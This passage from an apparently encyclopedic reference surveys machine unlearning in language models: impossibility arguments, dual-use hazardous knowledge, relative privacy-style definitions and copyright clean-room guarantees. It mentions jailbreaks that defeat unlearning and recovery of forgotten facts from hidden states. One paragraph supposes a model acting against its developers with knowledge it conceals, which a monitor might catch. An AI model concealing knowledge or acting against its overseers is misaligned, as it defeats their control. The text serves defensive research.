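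Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about weapons. If a developer removes every text that uses the word "bomb", the model can no longer connect the word to its meaning. But a user can describe a bomb by its properties, and the model may still contain enough chemistry knowledge to work out the rest. No unlearning method can do better than a model that was never trained on the removed texts, and that model has the same weakness. They conclude that developers who want to control what a model produces must also filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A refusal may also help a malicious user by showing which recipes are dangerous.

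*UnUnlearning* illustrates this argument but does not measure how often it succeeds, and it concerns the control of harmful or forbidden content, not privacy. It also differs from the theorem in what the user already knows. Someone who can describe a tiger as a big, striped cat knows nearly everything the developer removed, and the model mainly saves that person the work of reasoning from the description. Dwork and Naor's adversary does its own reasoning with little effort and needs only a missing fact. Its auxiliary information reveals almost nothing by itself. A user who has all the pieces but cannot put them together may gain a great deal from the model in practice, but the theorem does not count this as a gain because its proof sets no limit on how much reasoning people without access can do.

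Other researchers have looked at facts that a model can deduce from what it retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model still retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, so it can easily deduce that Mount Fuji is a volcano. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this idea to define unlearning more strictly. Let K be the facts that the model held before unlearning, U the facts that the method removed, and R a set of inference rules. The method "deeply unlearns" a target fact only if nobody can derive it from the remaining facts, K \ U, with the rules in R. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes achieving this by mapping the related facts that a model retains and removing the minimal set that breaks every verified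 path back to the target.

These definitions cover only the facts inside the model. Suppose a model has deeply unlearned the day of a private meeting, and a note says the meeting is on Tuesday if Mount Fuji has a crater and on Wednesday if it does not. A reader who knows nothing about the mountain cannot tell the day from the note alone, but can work it out by asking the model whether Mount Fuji has a crater. No fact in the model connects the crater to the meeting, so a search of its retained knowledge would not have found the link. To rule out every such note, the developer would have to remove every fact that a reader might not already know.

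### Dual-use knowledge

The developer's difficulty is worse when the permitted knowledge and the removed item belong to the same subject. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses dual-use knowledge, which people can use for good or harm. It distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge combine. A developer can remove the effect of particular training examples fairly easily. General knowledge spread over many texts is harder to remove, and capabilities are harder still, because no particular set of examples is responsible for them. For instance, a model that has unlearned certain methods of attacking computer systems may be able to reconstruct them from basic programming concepts.

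If a model can work out the removed item from the facts it retains, without outside information, then its weights still carry information about that item, and even the weaker claim that the item is absent from the weights is false. In the theorem's terms, μ is not small and removal has not succeeded. Dwork and Naor's argument covers the remaining cases, where the retained facts are not enough until someone adds a fact from outside. The same chemistry might lead to a removed procedure by itself in one case and only with a colleague's hint in another. A test of the model alone could detect the problem in the first case but might miss it in the second.

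Barez and colleagues want evaluations to examine whether the remaining knowledge can combine to recreate harmful capabilities, and whether removal withstands deliberate attempts to reverse it. Some of their concerns are conjectures, such as that a model that has unlearned hazardous chemistry may develop new synthesis routes that are harder to detect. But they also give a practical reason why developers cannot simply remove more, which is that some of the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps keep the model safe. A model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities in detail might fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings.

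They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a developer can identify the records to delete. This is compatible with Dwork and Naor's theorem, even though the theorem is itself about privacy. Deleting a person's records can end the records' influence on the model, which is a guarantee about the difference between two models. It cannot ensure that nobody will use the model to learn something about that person.

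### Deleted data and what users do with answers

Bogen and colleagues describe a real case in which leaving material out of the training data did not keep it out of a model's outputs. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so in that respect it is the "gold standard" model that an unlearning method would try to imitate. Yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data includes people's own photographs of him, for example from Disney World. The user needed no outside knowledge because the information came from the retained data, so this is a failure of removal, even though the developers left out exactly what they intended to. In a similar example about hazardous knowledge, Bogen and colleagues point out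 that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry.

Harmless answers from a model can still be put to harmful use. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source. The model might explain parts of the recipe that the user does not understand, or supply a single missing piece, such as a detail of one chemical reaction, that is innocuous by itself but completes what the user knows. This is close to Dwork and Naor's construction, with the user's recipe as the auxiliary information and the reaction as the permitted answer. The recipe is much more informative than the note in the proof, but a real person might have it. Whether someone can make the molecule therefore depends on the user as well as the model, so changing the model alone cannot settle it. Bogen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether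 the user could have found the missing detail with an ordinary search engine.

They advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare language models with personal computers, which people can adapt to almost any task. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a computer useless only for harmful tasks. A device with few uses, such as a toaster, can't be used to design a weapon, but it also can't do most other things.

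## The case that absence from the weights survives the argument

The examples of the coins, the bakery and the rebuilt tiger all count against a promise that nobody gains anything from access to a model. A developer could instead promise only that the removed item is absent from the weights, which Dwork and Naor's theorem doesn't refute. There are also reasons to doubt that the theorem matters much for language models in practice.

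### Two worlds and one date

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state the modest promise exactly. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, the correct answer, or 1949. A second world might differ from ours only in that the WHO began in 1949, so that every encyclopaedia there gives that year. A developer in each world trains a model and then applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the answer, someone who studied one of the two finished models could do no better than chance at guessing which world it came from. The weights may still differ, because training involves random choices, but the differences must not depend on the year.

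In symbols, Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger say that U fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the measure used in the coin example. If both years are equally likely beforehand and someone can read the right one from the weights 75 per cent of the time, the weights carry at least 0.19 of the one bit in Y. They carry zero only if no way of reading them does better than 50 per cent.

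The formula contains only the weights and the answer, whereas Dwork and Naor's attack also needs a note. In the coin example, the permitted answer had zero mutual information with the removed one. The permitted answer and the note together gave one bit, but that zero did not change. The theorem also assumes a mechanism that almost never gives away the secret by itself, which is close to absence, so it cannot prove that absence is impossible.

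In cryptographic terms, the permitted answers in the proof supply the one-time pad, and the note is the coded message. A pad has no connection with the message later encoded with it, so it would be strange to say that the pad contains the message.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses a method that makes this more precise. The method divides what two sources reveal about a third thing into four parts: what only the first reveals, what only the second reveals, what both reveal, and what emerges only from using them together, called synergistic information. The paper applies the method to a model before and after unlearning, but it works for any two sources, including a model and a note. The mutual information between the model and the removed item includes everything the model reveals by itself, whether or not the note also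 reveals it, but excludes the synergy. Absence from the weights therefore places no limit on synergy, and in the coin example all the information is synergistic.

Absence from the weights still gives a developer a strong guarantee. Under the data-processing inequality, a rule of information theory, no computation on data can increase what the data reveals about something else. If the weights carry no information about the date, then no prompt, translation, inspection of the model's internal numbers, further training or technique yet to be invented can extract it. The one condition is that nothing else used in the attack is connected with the answer. A prompt by someone who doesn't know the date meets this condition, but a note by someone who does may not.

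### Removing knowledge and hiding it

Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher who did this work at Redwood Research, has argued for removing information from the weights instead of making it harder to reach. Bogen and colleagues draw much the same distinction between removal and suppression. Most tests of unlearning look only at a model's answers, and Deeb and Roger point out that such tests measure how readily the model uses its knowledge. Their example is RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's internal calculations on harmful prompts. RMU held up well against many automated attacks, but hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) defeated it. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a developer who relies on hiding knowledge never knows whether the next one will work.

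*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) describes one way hidden knowledge survives. Some methods train a model on false statements about a person until it gives those instead of the true ones. Asked where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, such a model might answer Berlin. Given a choice of Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin, it may still pick Rantzau, the correct answer, because it retains the original connection. A model that had lost the fact would give the three places almost equal probability.

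Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between a model's answers and its internal state can be arbitrarily large. (Their paper has the same title as the source of the Mount Fuji example, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*) At each step, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer converts the list into a probability for each possible next word. Suppose that moving the hidden state in one particular direction encodes a person's birth year. If such a move makes the final layer raise every word's score equally, the probabilities do not change. The hidden state may then carry any amount of information about the year without the answers revealing any of it. Someone who has downloaded the weights could replace the final layer with one that reveals the year.

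Roger is also concerned about models that might one day act against their developers. Such a model could use knowledge that it doesn't show to users, but it would have to rediscover knowledge that had been removed from its weights, perhaps in written reasoning that a monitor could read. Removal would help less with a much more capable model, which might rediscover a lot.

Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires, since making information hard enough to reach might suffice. They prefer removal because resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to assess and researchers have tended to overestimate it. They check for removal by training the model further on some of the facts meant to be removed and then testing it on others. This method needs facts that cannot be inferred from one another, so it suits dates better than skills. They note that the ability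 to write computer code would be hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Does anyone write such notes?

Dwork and Naor grant that their adversary is contrived, since whoever writes the note already knows the secret and could just pass it on. If such notes never occur, a developer could reasonably ignore them and still claim, for practical purposes, that access gives no gain.

Critics of differential privacy have made similar complaints about unrealistic adversaries. Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy warned in *Fool's Gold*, a 2014 law journal article, that treating differential privacy as the gold standard would be "a disastrous mistake", because it usually produces either very wrong research results or useless protection. *An exercise in careful misreading* (2014), a blog post by a researcher who works on differential privacy, replied that they had judged the whole definition by one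 way of meeting it, adding noise to the results. In the comments, a reader who described doing medical research objected to the adversary. Differential privacy protects a patient in a data set of 100 million visits even from someone who holds all the other records, and the reader considered it useless in practice to assume such an adversary. Another commenter noticed that *Fool's Gold* mocks the height parable but later raises essentially the same problem, using the example of a doctor who treats mostly diabetic patients. Presumably the point is that an average for that doctor's patients reveals a good deal about each of them.

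Most of this criticism is about the drawbacks of differential privacy and doesn't affect the impossibility result. Noise that spoils a researcher's results doesn't make it easier to meet Dalenius's goal, which is a stricter standard. The objection to the adversary is more relevant, and the best answer is that partial knowledge leaks without anyone planning it. In *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea*, the official who praised a charity donor didn't mean to reveal the amount donated.

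Technical writing also produces accidental notes, though this argument is this reference's own. Experts writing for readers with the same training leave out what those readers know. A chemist's notebook may say to run a step "as usual, but ten degrees cooler", since any colleague knows the usual temperature. An outsider can't follow the instruction without that temperature, which a language model can supply. The chemist didn't intend to help the outsider and may have written the line years before the model existed.

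One line of a notebook contains only a small part of a procedure, but it shows that auxiliary information can take the required form without a malicious author. How often that happens and how much someone gains by combining such a line with a model are empirical questions.

### Learning a general truth

Another objection is that learning general facts from a database or a model is not a breach. Dwork and Naor themselves are among the objectors, and were two of the ten researchers who signed *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), a response to a working paper about the 2020 US census. The working paper had tested how well someone could predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. Predictions using differentially private census data were about as accurate as those using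 the older data, and the working paper's authors concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

Bun and colleagues compare this to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man, Mr. S, smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. Researchers established the link before he was born, so their study can't have violated his privacy. To say that it did would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They also point out that the prediction isn't tied to the individual, since it may change if the input changes from smoker to non-smoker or if a voter moves to another part of the country.

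*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same criticism of the whole tradition of comparing what someone can learn about a person from a data release with what they would have known without it. Under that comparison, every general finding counts as a privacy violation. Dalenius's goal uses this comparison, so on this view the impossibility theorem mainly shows that he chose the wrong one. A model that tells a user the boiling point of a solvent has taught them some chemistry, and if they combine the number with a stolen note, the breach is the theft.

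Some privacy researchers disagree. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang study non-independent reasoning, or learning about one record from others that follow the same distribution. They observe that differential privacy treats such reasoning as harmless by assumption, but that it could disclose private information about somebody if it were accurate enough. In Bogen and colleagues' hypothetical case, a model infers a woman's health from the records of similar people. For Bun and colleagues, that is a statistical prediction of the same kind as the one about Mr. S., but Han and Wang would want to know how accurate it was before treating it as harmless.

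Neither position transfers easily to dangerous knowledge. Bun and colleagues rely on a difference between facts about a person and facts about a population. A procedure for making a toxin isn't about any person. It is a general truth that works the same way for everyone, and the developer has decided that users should not learn it. Treating some science as an attack was an absurd result for the census, but a developer who removes hazardous knowledge has roughly that policy. The objection therefore can't excuse a model that teaches the removed procedure.

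The argument still applies to the permitted knowledge. A user who asks for a boiling point learns nothing the developer meant to withhold, so it would be unreasonable to call the answer a failure of unlearning. If the user then combines the boiling point with the note, the developer has broken a promise that access to the model gives no gain, but not a promise that the withheld knowledge is absent from the weights.

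### Adversaries who already have the training text

A third objection seems to have no published source, so the reasoning here is this reference's own. Suppose that a developer trains a model only on public text, after filtering out the removed item, and that the adversary holds all of the text that remains. Training computes the weights from that text and some random choices, such as the starting values of the weights, and those choices have nothing to do with the item. So this adversary learns nothing new about the item from the model, even with a note, as long as the note's author didn't use the finished model. In the terms of the proof, the permitted answers have no min-entropy except what the random choices contribute, and Dalenius's goal is met almost trivially.

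The "almost" covers notes encrypted with a pad that their author built from the finished model's replies. A second model trained on the same text would probably give somewhat different replies, so the adversary needs the original model to read the notes. But the model then serves only as a key, and an unpublished diary could do the same, so this is a weak reason to worry about models.

The argument is valid for all other notes, but it also undermines the developer's reason for removing the knowledge. If possessing public text counts as knowing everything in it, then an unfiltered model trained on public text also gives its users nothing, because the dangerous procedure was in the text as well. A developer who removes public knowledge must believe that a model helps people who could, in principle, have found that knowledge themselves.

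A model gives people time and skill, even if they have access to the same text. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 200,000 years to finish a collection of ten trillion words. Even a person who found the right three documents might not understand them or see how they fit together. Mutual information ignores the time and skill required, because it measures what an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could work out. By that measure, a mathematician's proof adds nothing for a reader who already has the axioms.

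Cryptographers face the same difficulty. In common systems of public-key encryption, the public key mathematically determines the private key, and messages are safe only because computing the private key from the public one takes an enormous amount of work. Publishing the private key would therefore reveal no new information, measured in bits. Cryptographers reject that conclusion, and definitions such as semantic security avoid it by considering only what an eavesdropper can feasibly compute. Considering only what people without the model can feasibly compute would likewise make the model's help count as a gain. The proof would then presumably need permitted answers that are hard to compute, rather than unknown.

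The objection therefore succeeds completely when anyone could look up the missing information in a minute, and it is weakest when only a specialist could find or explain that information.

### Answers that someone could guess

Deeb and Roger's definition has a difficulty even without an adversary who has a note, because people can often guess an answer from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger observe that anyone who knows what the WHO is and has a basic sense of history can rule out that it began a million years ago. They therefore restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the WHO began in 1948 or 1949.

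Much of what developers want to remove isn't like that. Suppose the question is when the WHO began, and someone with no relevant knowledge considers each of a hundred years equally likely, which is about 6.6 bits of uncertainty. A model has lost every mention of the date, but its weights still encode that the WHO is an agency of the United Nations and that the United Nations began in 1945. If this narrows the range to ten years, 3.3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights carry the other 3.3 bits about the date. To bring the weights' share to zero, the developer would have to remove the facts about the United Nations too.

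An obvious repair is to measure only the information left over after accounting for the permitted knowledge, G, so that the condition becomes I(U(θ); Y | G) = 0. The model in the example would meet this condition, because its 3.3 bits all come from facts that the developer meant to keep. Sun and colleagues use a related standard, which requires a model's uncertainty about an answer to be about the same as that of a model whose training data left out that fact.

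The repair works well for dates, and a model no longer fails for knowing about the United Nations, but the repair can go badly wrong for hazards. If the permitted chemistry is enough for a good reasoner to derive a dangerous procedure, then G already determines Y. No information about Y remains beyond G, so a model satisfies the condition even if it explains the whole procedure to anyone who asks. The phrase "no information" has no definite meaning until the developer decides how much guessing to allow. The developer also has to check the model's actual answers.

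A model could also meet the original definition while storing the removed item in coded form. If the weights held the item combined with a one-time pad, and only the developer had the pad, the weights alone would contain no information about the item. This is the coin example with the roles reversed, so that the model is the coded message and the outside information is the key. Ordinary unlearning is very unlikely to produce such a model by accident, but the example shows that zero mutual information isn't quite the same as never having had the knowledge.

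Recent audits suggest that current methods fall well short of the standard. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that methods that obscure a fact by adding false ones often fail when the model is asked yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. In 2026, Goel and colleagues found that, after every major method they tested, they could still tell from the models' internal states which texts the models were supposed to have forgotten. Reisizadeh and colleagues, also in 2026, recovered substantial amounts of the forgotten content itself from hidden states on three standard benchmarks.

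## Definitions that compare a model with one that never saw the data

A developer who claims that a model holds no information about a date has to decide how much guessing to allow, because a model that knows when the United Nations began can narrow down when the WHO did. The developer can allow as much guessing as the reference model could do. The reference model is trained from scratch without the forget set, so it has every clue in the retained data, and the developer promises only that the treated model is almost the same. This is a relative definition, which limits what a model adds compared with a stated alternative.

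### Almost the same as the reference model

Training involves random choices, so retraining could produce many different models, some likelier than others. Let θ′ be the model that comes out of the unlearning method and θ_R the reference model. The usual condition, which *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) takes from the literature on differential privacy, is that for every set S of possible models

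Pr[θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

and that the inequality also holds with the two models swapped. A method that meets the condition for every training set and forget set achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call this exact unlearning and say that it is rarely attainable for large models.

The number ε works as it does in differential privacy, and δ allows for rare events that violate the bound on the ratio. A method that did nothing one time in a hundred and retrained properly the other 99 would satisfy the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, so useful values of δ are far smaller than 0.01.

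Definitions differ slightly in what they compare the unlearned model with. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that some algorithm without access to the forget set could have produced nearly the same result, and shows how older definitions fit this pattern. In some, that algorithm is plain retraining, and in others it is retraining followed by an unlearning step with nothing to unlearn, which lets a method add random noise to its output without failing the comparison. A method that always returned the same useless model would meet the loosest of these definitions perfectly, so *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* also requires that a request to delete nothing leave the model nearly unchanged.

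### The same note with either model

Auxiliary information does not break this guarantee. Suppose that an adversary, A, holds a note, z, and wins by producing the removed item. Then

Pr[A wins, given z and θ′] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A wins, given z and θ_R] + δ,

because the note is the same on both sides, and the models from which this adversary would win with this note are just one of the sets S that the definition covers. The adversary may read the weights, train the model further or have unlimited computing power. If it makes random choices, the inequality holds for each choice and therefore on average.

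If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, an adversary with a 1 per cent chance of getting the item from the reference model has at most about a 1.65 per cent chance of getting it from the unlearned model. This holds however much auxiliary information the adversary has, provided that the 1 per cent already takes that information into account.

If the reference model and the note together give the adversary a 90 per cent chance of success, the same calculation gives a limit of 148 per cent, which rules nothing out. The swapped inequality helps a little, since it keeps the adversary's chance of failure above about 6 per cent. That still allows the adversary to succeed almost 94 per cent of the time, which is too often for the secret to be considered safe.

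The coin example is the extreme case. The unlearned model and the reference model both hold W, the permitted answer, so a reader with the note Y ⊕ W can get Y from either with certainty. The guarantee holds with ε = 0, but the removed item is still exposed, as Terry Gross's height is under differential privacy.

Dwork and Naor's theorem does not apply to this definition because the baseline is different. In their proof, the person without access has only the note. Under this definition, that person also has the reference model, which may be nearly as useful to them as the model under test.

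### Notes taken from the original model

The one-line argument holds only if the note is independent of the random choices in training and unlearning. A note copied from the model before unlearning may depend on those choices.

An unlearning method can meet this kind of definition exactly and still let a user recover the deleted data, as a small example constructed for this reference shows. The item to be removed is a single bit, Y. The training program tosses a fair coin, R, and stores Y ⊕ R if Y is in the training data and R if it is not. To delete Y, the unlearning method XORs the stored bit with Y, which leaves R. This has the same distribution as the result of retraining without Y, so the method achieves unlearning with ε = δ = 0. But a user who saved the original stored bit, Y ⊕ R, can XOR it with R to recover Y. If the developer had retrained with a fresh coin toss, the saved bit would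 have revealed nothing about Y.

Real attacks of this type compare the model before and after a deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, describe the simplest one, in which a curator publishes an exact total, Alice withdraws her figure, and the curator publishes the new total. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract one from the other to get Alice's figure. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) measures the problem for trained models with a privacy gain, defined as the information that the original and unlearned models together reveal about whether a record was in the training data, minus what a single model reveals. The gain is positive if unlearning visibly changes the model's behaviour differently on records that were in the data than on records that were not.

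Some definitions exclude such comparisons on purpose. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) assumes an adversary who sees only what the curator releases after the deletion, on the ground that the right to be forgotten does not cover attacks that use information from before the request. Even so, the paper proves that a method that perfectly satisfies an existing definition can expose deleted records when people choose their deletion requests after seeing earlier results. In an example of this from Cohen and colleagues, someone reads Alice's message on a public noticeboard, then has Bob's entry deleted if she mentioned Bob and Charlie's if she did not. The board also deletes Alice's message and keeps no copy, but the remaining entries still reveal whether she mentioned Bob.

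Brimhall and colleagues instead give the adversary the original model, the full training data and the forget set, and require that the adversary still be unable to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The method in the single-bit example would fail this test, because the adversary could check whether the old and new stored bits differ by exactly Y. The test is a sound way to look for traces of the deleted data. It is less useful to a developer whose original model revealed the removed item outright, since anyone who kept a copy of that model can still get the item from it.

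Even perfect retraining can expose people who never asked for deletion. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and a curator publishes the median, 40. If the person earning 60 thousand withdraws and the curator recomputes the median, taking the lower of the two middle values, the result is 30, which is somebody else's salary. Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that a curator can perform with a form of differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. Once the curator allows deletions and retrains perfectly each time, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole data set by withdrawing those records one at a time. Their definition requires that such an attacker learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first release and the withdrawn values already reveal.

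### Knowledge spread over many documents

All these definitions take the forget set as given. One person's medical records or a pirated novel make a clear forget set, but a hazardous subject does not. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making should remove only step-by-step instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry. After deciding, the developer would still have to find every textbook chapter, patent and forum post that contributes to the knowledge being removed.

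Differential privacy seems to avoid this problem, because a model that would be almost the same without any one record has in a sense unlearned every record in advance. Cohen and colleagues mention a folk version, in which the curator publishes one differentially private result and then ignores all deletion requests. But the guarantee has to cover everyone who might request deletion, or every document on the subject, and it weakens as the number of people or documents grows.

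*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) gives the standard bound. If one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, then c records can change it by at most e^(εc). This follows from removing the records one at a time and multiplying the factors. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1 and an adversary with a 1 per cent chance of getting the item from a model that saw none of the documents.

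| Documents on the subject | Largest factor | Limit on the adversary's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 148 | none |

The allowance δ grows even faster, to c × e^((c−1)ε) × δ, which for 50 documents is about 6,700 times its original size.

These are worst cases, and 50 real documents may have much less influence. A developer who wanted to prove that the influence was small could choose a smaller ε. For 50 documents, ε = 0.01 brings the factor back to 1.65, and for 10,000 documents the same factor requires ε = 0.00005. However, differential privacy protects every group of that size equally, so with ε that small the model could hardly learn anything that appears in only 10,000 documents, whether the subject was a nerve agent or a minor language.

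Unlearning a named forget set avoids this in principle, since a single ε can cover the whole set, whatever its size. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, stresses the importance of understanding when unlearning can be more efficient than protecting a whole group in advance. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) describes an earlier result that differentially private training alone can handle strictly fewer deletions than methods that also store extra information about the training data. Differential privacy can pass Brimhall and colleagues' strict test if the adversary can only query the model, but the resulting model is no more useful than one with random weights.

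### What the forget set adds

Documents in the forget set usually share some content with documents outside it. A leaked laboratory manual might give the boiling point of a solvent, which is in every handbook, and the pressure for a secret process, which is nowhere else. An unlearning method should remove only the pressure. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark whose full title is *Do Not Unlearn Shared Knowledge*, points out that this overlap complicates a common test, which checks whether a model treats the forget set like text it has never seen. Unseen text may have nothing in common with the retained data, so a model that correctly kept the shared knowledge could still predict the forget set better than the unseen text.

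Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, base their definition of marginal unlearning on this distinction. Marginal unlearning removes only what the forget set contributes beyond the retained data. They also want a condition that people can check without a reference model, since a developer who had one would have no reason to unlearn.

In Xu and Strohmer's set-up, the model receives inputs drawn either from the retained data alone or from a mixture of the retained data and the forget set, and a label, Z, records which. If the model's outputs, S′, carry no information about Z, then I(S′; Z) = 0 and the forget set has left no distinct trace. Training minimises a weighted sum of I(S′; Z) and the loss of useful performance. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under added requirements on performance, I(S′; Z) = 0 is enough for the model to match a good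 retrained model. They also prove that a retrained model must satisfy this condition unless small changes in its input cause abrupt changes in its output.

An auditor would have to set the threshold for I(S′; Z) according to the size of the forget set. If the mixture pools the two sets and the forget set makes up 1 per cent of the pool, then by this reference's calculation the label can never carry more than 0.01 bits of information, even if the model reproduces the forget set word for word.

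For hazardous knowledge, the main weakness of marginal unlearning is duplication. If two manuals teach the same procedure and the forget set contains only one, that manual adds nothing beyond the retained data. Marginal unlearning can then succeed even though the model can still explain the procedure, as could a model retrained without the forget set. The definition measures the influence of particular documents, but the developer wants to remove the procedure.

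### Clean-room protection in copyright

Copyright lawyers face a similar question, because when a user obtains a protected text from a model, the fault may lie with the model or with the user. US copyright law protects the expression in a work but not its ideas, so a second author may write a book on the same theme if the wording is original. To prove copying, the owner must show that the new work is substantially similar to the old one and that the second author had access to the old one.

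In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed near access-freeness, a definition that turns the requirement of access into a comparison between models. For each protected work, c, there is a safe model that never saw it. A model p is near access-free if, for every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y | x).

If k is small and the safe model would almost never produce something close to c, then p would almost never do so either. We can assume this about the safe model only if the prompt has nothing to do with c.

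*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) shows that the main method for building near access-free models can produce a model that copies a protected work. The method splits the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the training program files each work under a summary of its ideas and returns the work when a user types the summary. In one of Cohen's examples, the work is Dr Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and the prompt asks for advice in rhyme about proceeding in life. The model that saw the book returns it with certainty, so it gives every other text a probability of zero. The other model gives the book a tiny probability, perhaps one in a trillion. The smaller values are therefore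 one in a trillion for the book and zero for everything else, and scaling raises the book's probability to 1.

The user typed only ideas, which anyone may use, and received the exact text. The method's guarantee still holds because it lets k depend on the prompt. For this prompt k is about 40, which allows the model to be about a trillion times more likely to produce the text than a model that never saw the data.

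A small, fixed k does not solve the problem either, since the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. With k = 0.1, a model may answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question 53.6 per cent of the time when the safe model does so half the time. If the direction of the bias encodes one bit of a protected work, asking the question about a thousand times will reveal that bit with 99 per cent confidence. Cohen proves that a user can reconstruct a whole training set in a similar way, however small k is.

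Cohen's own definition therefore covers everything a user does. The user is a procedure that starts with some auxiliary information, queries the model any number of times and produces a finished work. The auxiliary information "represents everything the user knows that is external to the model". It has no limits, so it may include the protected work itself. In his example, Alice is writing a children's book and owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham*.

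The definition uses a hypothetical clean room, in which the developer has trained the model without c or anything derived from it, and the same user has the same auxiliary information. A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work and whatever auxiliary information they hold, they have at most a β chance of copying the work in the clean room. This includes protected works that were not in the original training data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model.

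Alice can own the book and still be blameless, because the condition concerns what she would do with it in the clean room. The guarantee covers her if she would write her own story there, but not if she would type out the book, since she would then be copying without any help from the real model.

Cohen proves that differentially private training gives this protection when at most one item in the training data derives from any protected work. Removing a work then changes at most one record, so one factor of e^ε is enough. He adds up the risk over all N protected works in the data, which gives κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a one in ten risk of copying needs a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million for this case, which seems to leave out the factor e^ε. He guesses that a conscientious user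 could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. Every user in that range would meet his figure, but only those near one in a billion would meet the smaller one.

Cohen admits that nobody, not even the user, can check whether a user is blameless. He also considers it hopeless to remove duplicates this thoroughly from a data set big enough to train a large model from scratch, and suggests doing it for smaller jobs, such as further training on tens of thousands of items.

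### The same definition applied to hazardous knowledge

This reference's own adaptation replaces the protected work with the removed item, for example a procedure for making a toxin, and replaces copying with producing a working version. The clean model is one trained without any document that teaches the procedure. A user is β-limited if their chance of success with the clean model is at most β, and the developer promises that no β-limited user has more than a κ chance with the released model. If the developer has achieved (ε, δ)-unlearning, the promise holds with κ = e^ε × β + δ. For a novice whose chance with the clean model is one in 10,000, ε = 0.5 gives at most about 1.65 in 10,000, plus δ.

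Cohen's definition requires a user to be blameless whatever they know, and this requirement does not carry over to dangerous knowledge. It is reasonable for copyright, because a user can own a book and choose not to copy it. But someone who wants a toxin and has the full recipe will use it. No determined user could be β-limited for every possible piece of auxiliary information, so the guarantee would cover none of the users it was meant for. The developer would have to specify which auxiliary information counts, which means fixing what the adversary is assumed to know.

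Even with that change, the definition does not cover users who would succeed with the clean model, such as the friend in the bakery example or an outsider who holds the chemist's notebook. In copyright, the definition is meant to exclude these people, because a user who would have copied anyway is to blame for the copying. But a toxin harms its victims just as much if its maker is to blame, or if the clean model would have been equally helpful.

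Still, the adaptation separates two kinds of harm that developers tend to treat as one. It limits the harm due to the removed documents, for which a developer who included them is plausibly responsible, but not the harm due to knowledge of ordinary chemistry. A regulator concerned with total harm would need a comparison with no model at all.

### Obstacles to matching a retrained model

A developer may be unable to produce the reference model without retraining. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study local methods, which use only the forget set to compute changes to the weights. The simplest is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set, so that the model becomes less likely to reproduce it. Local methods take little compute because they don't process the rest of the training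 data.

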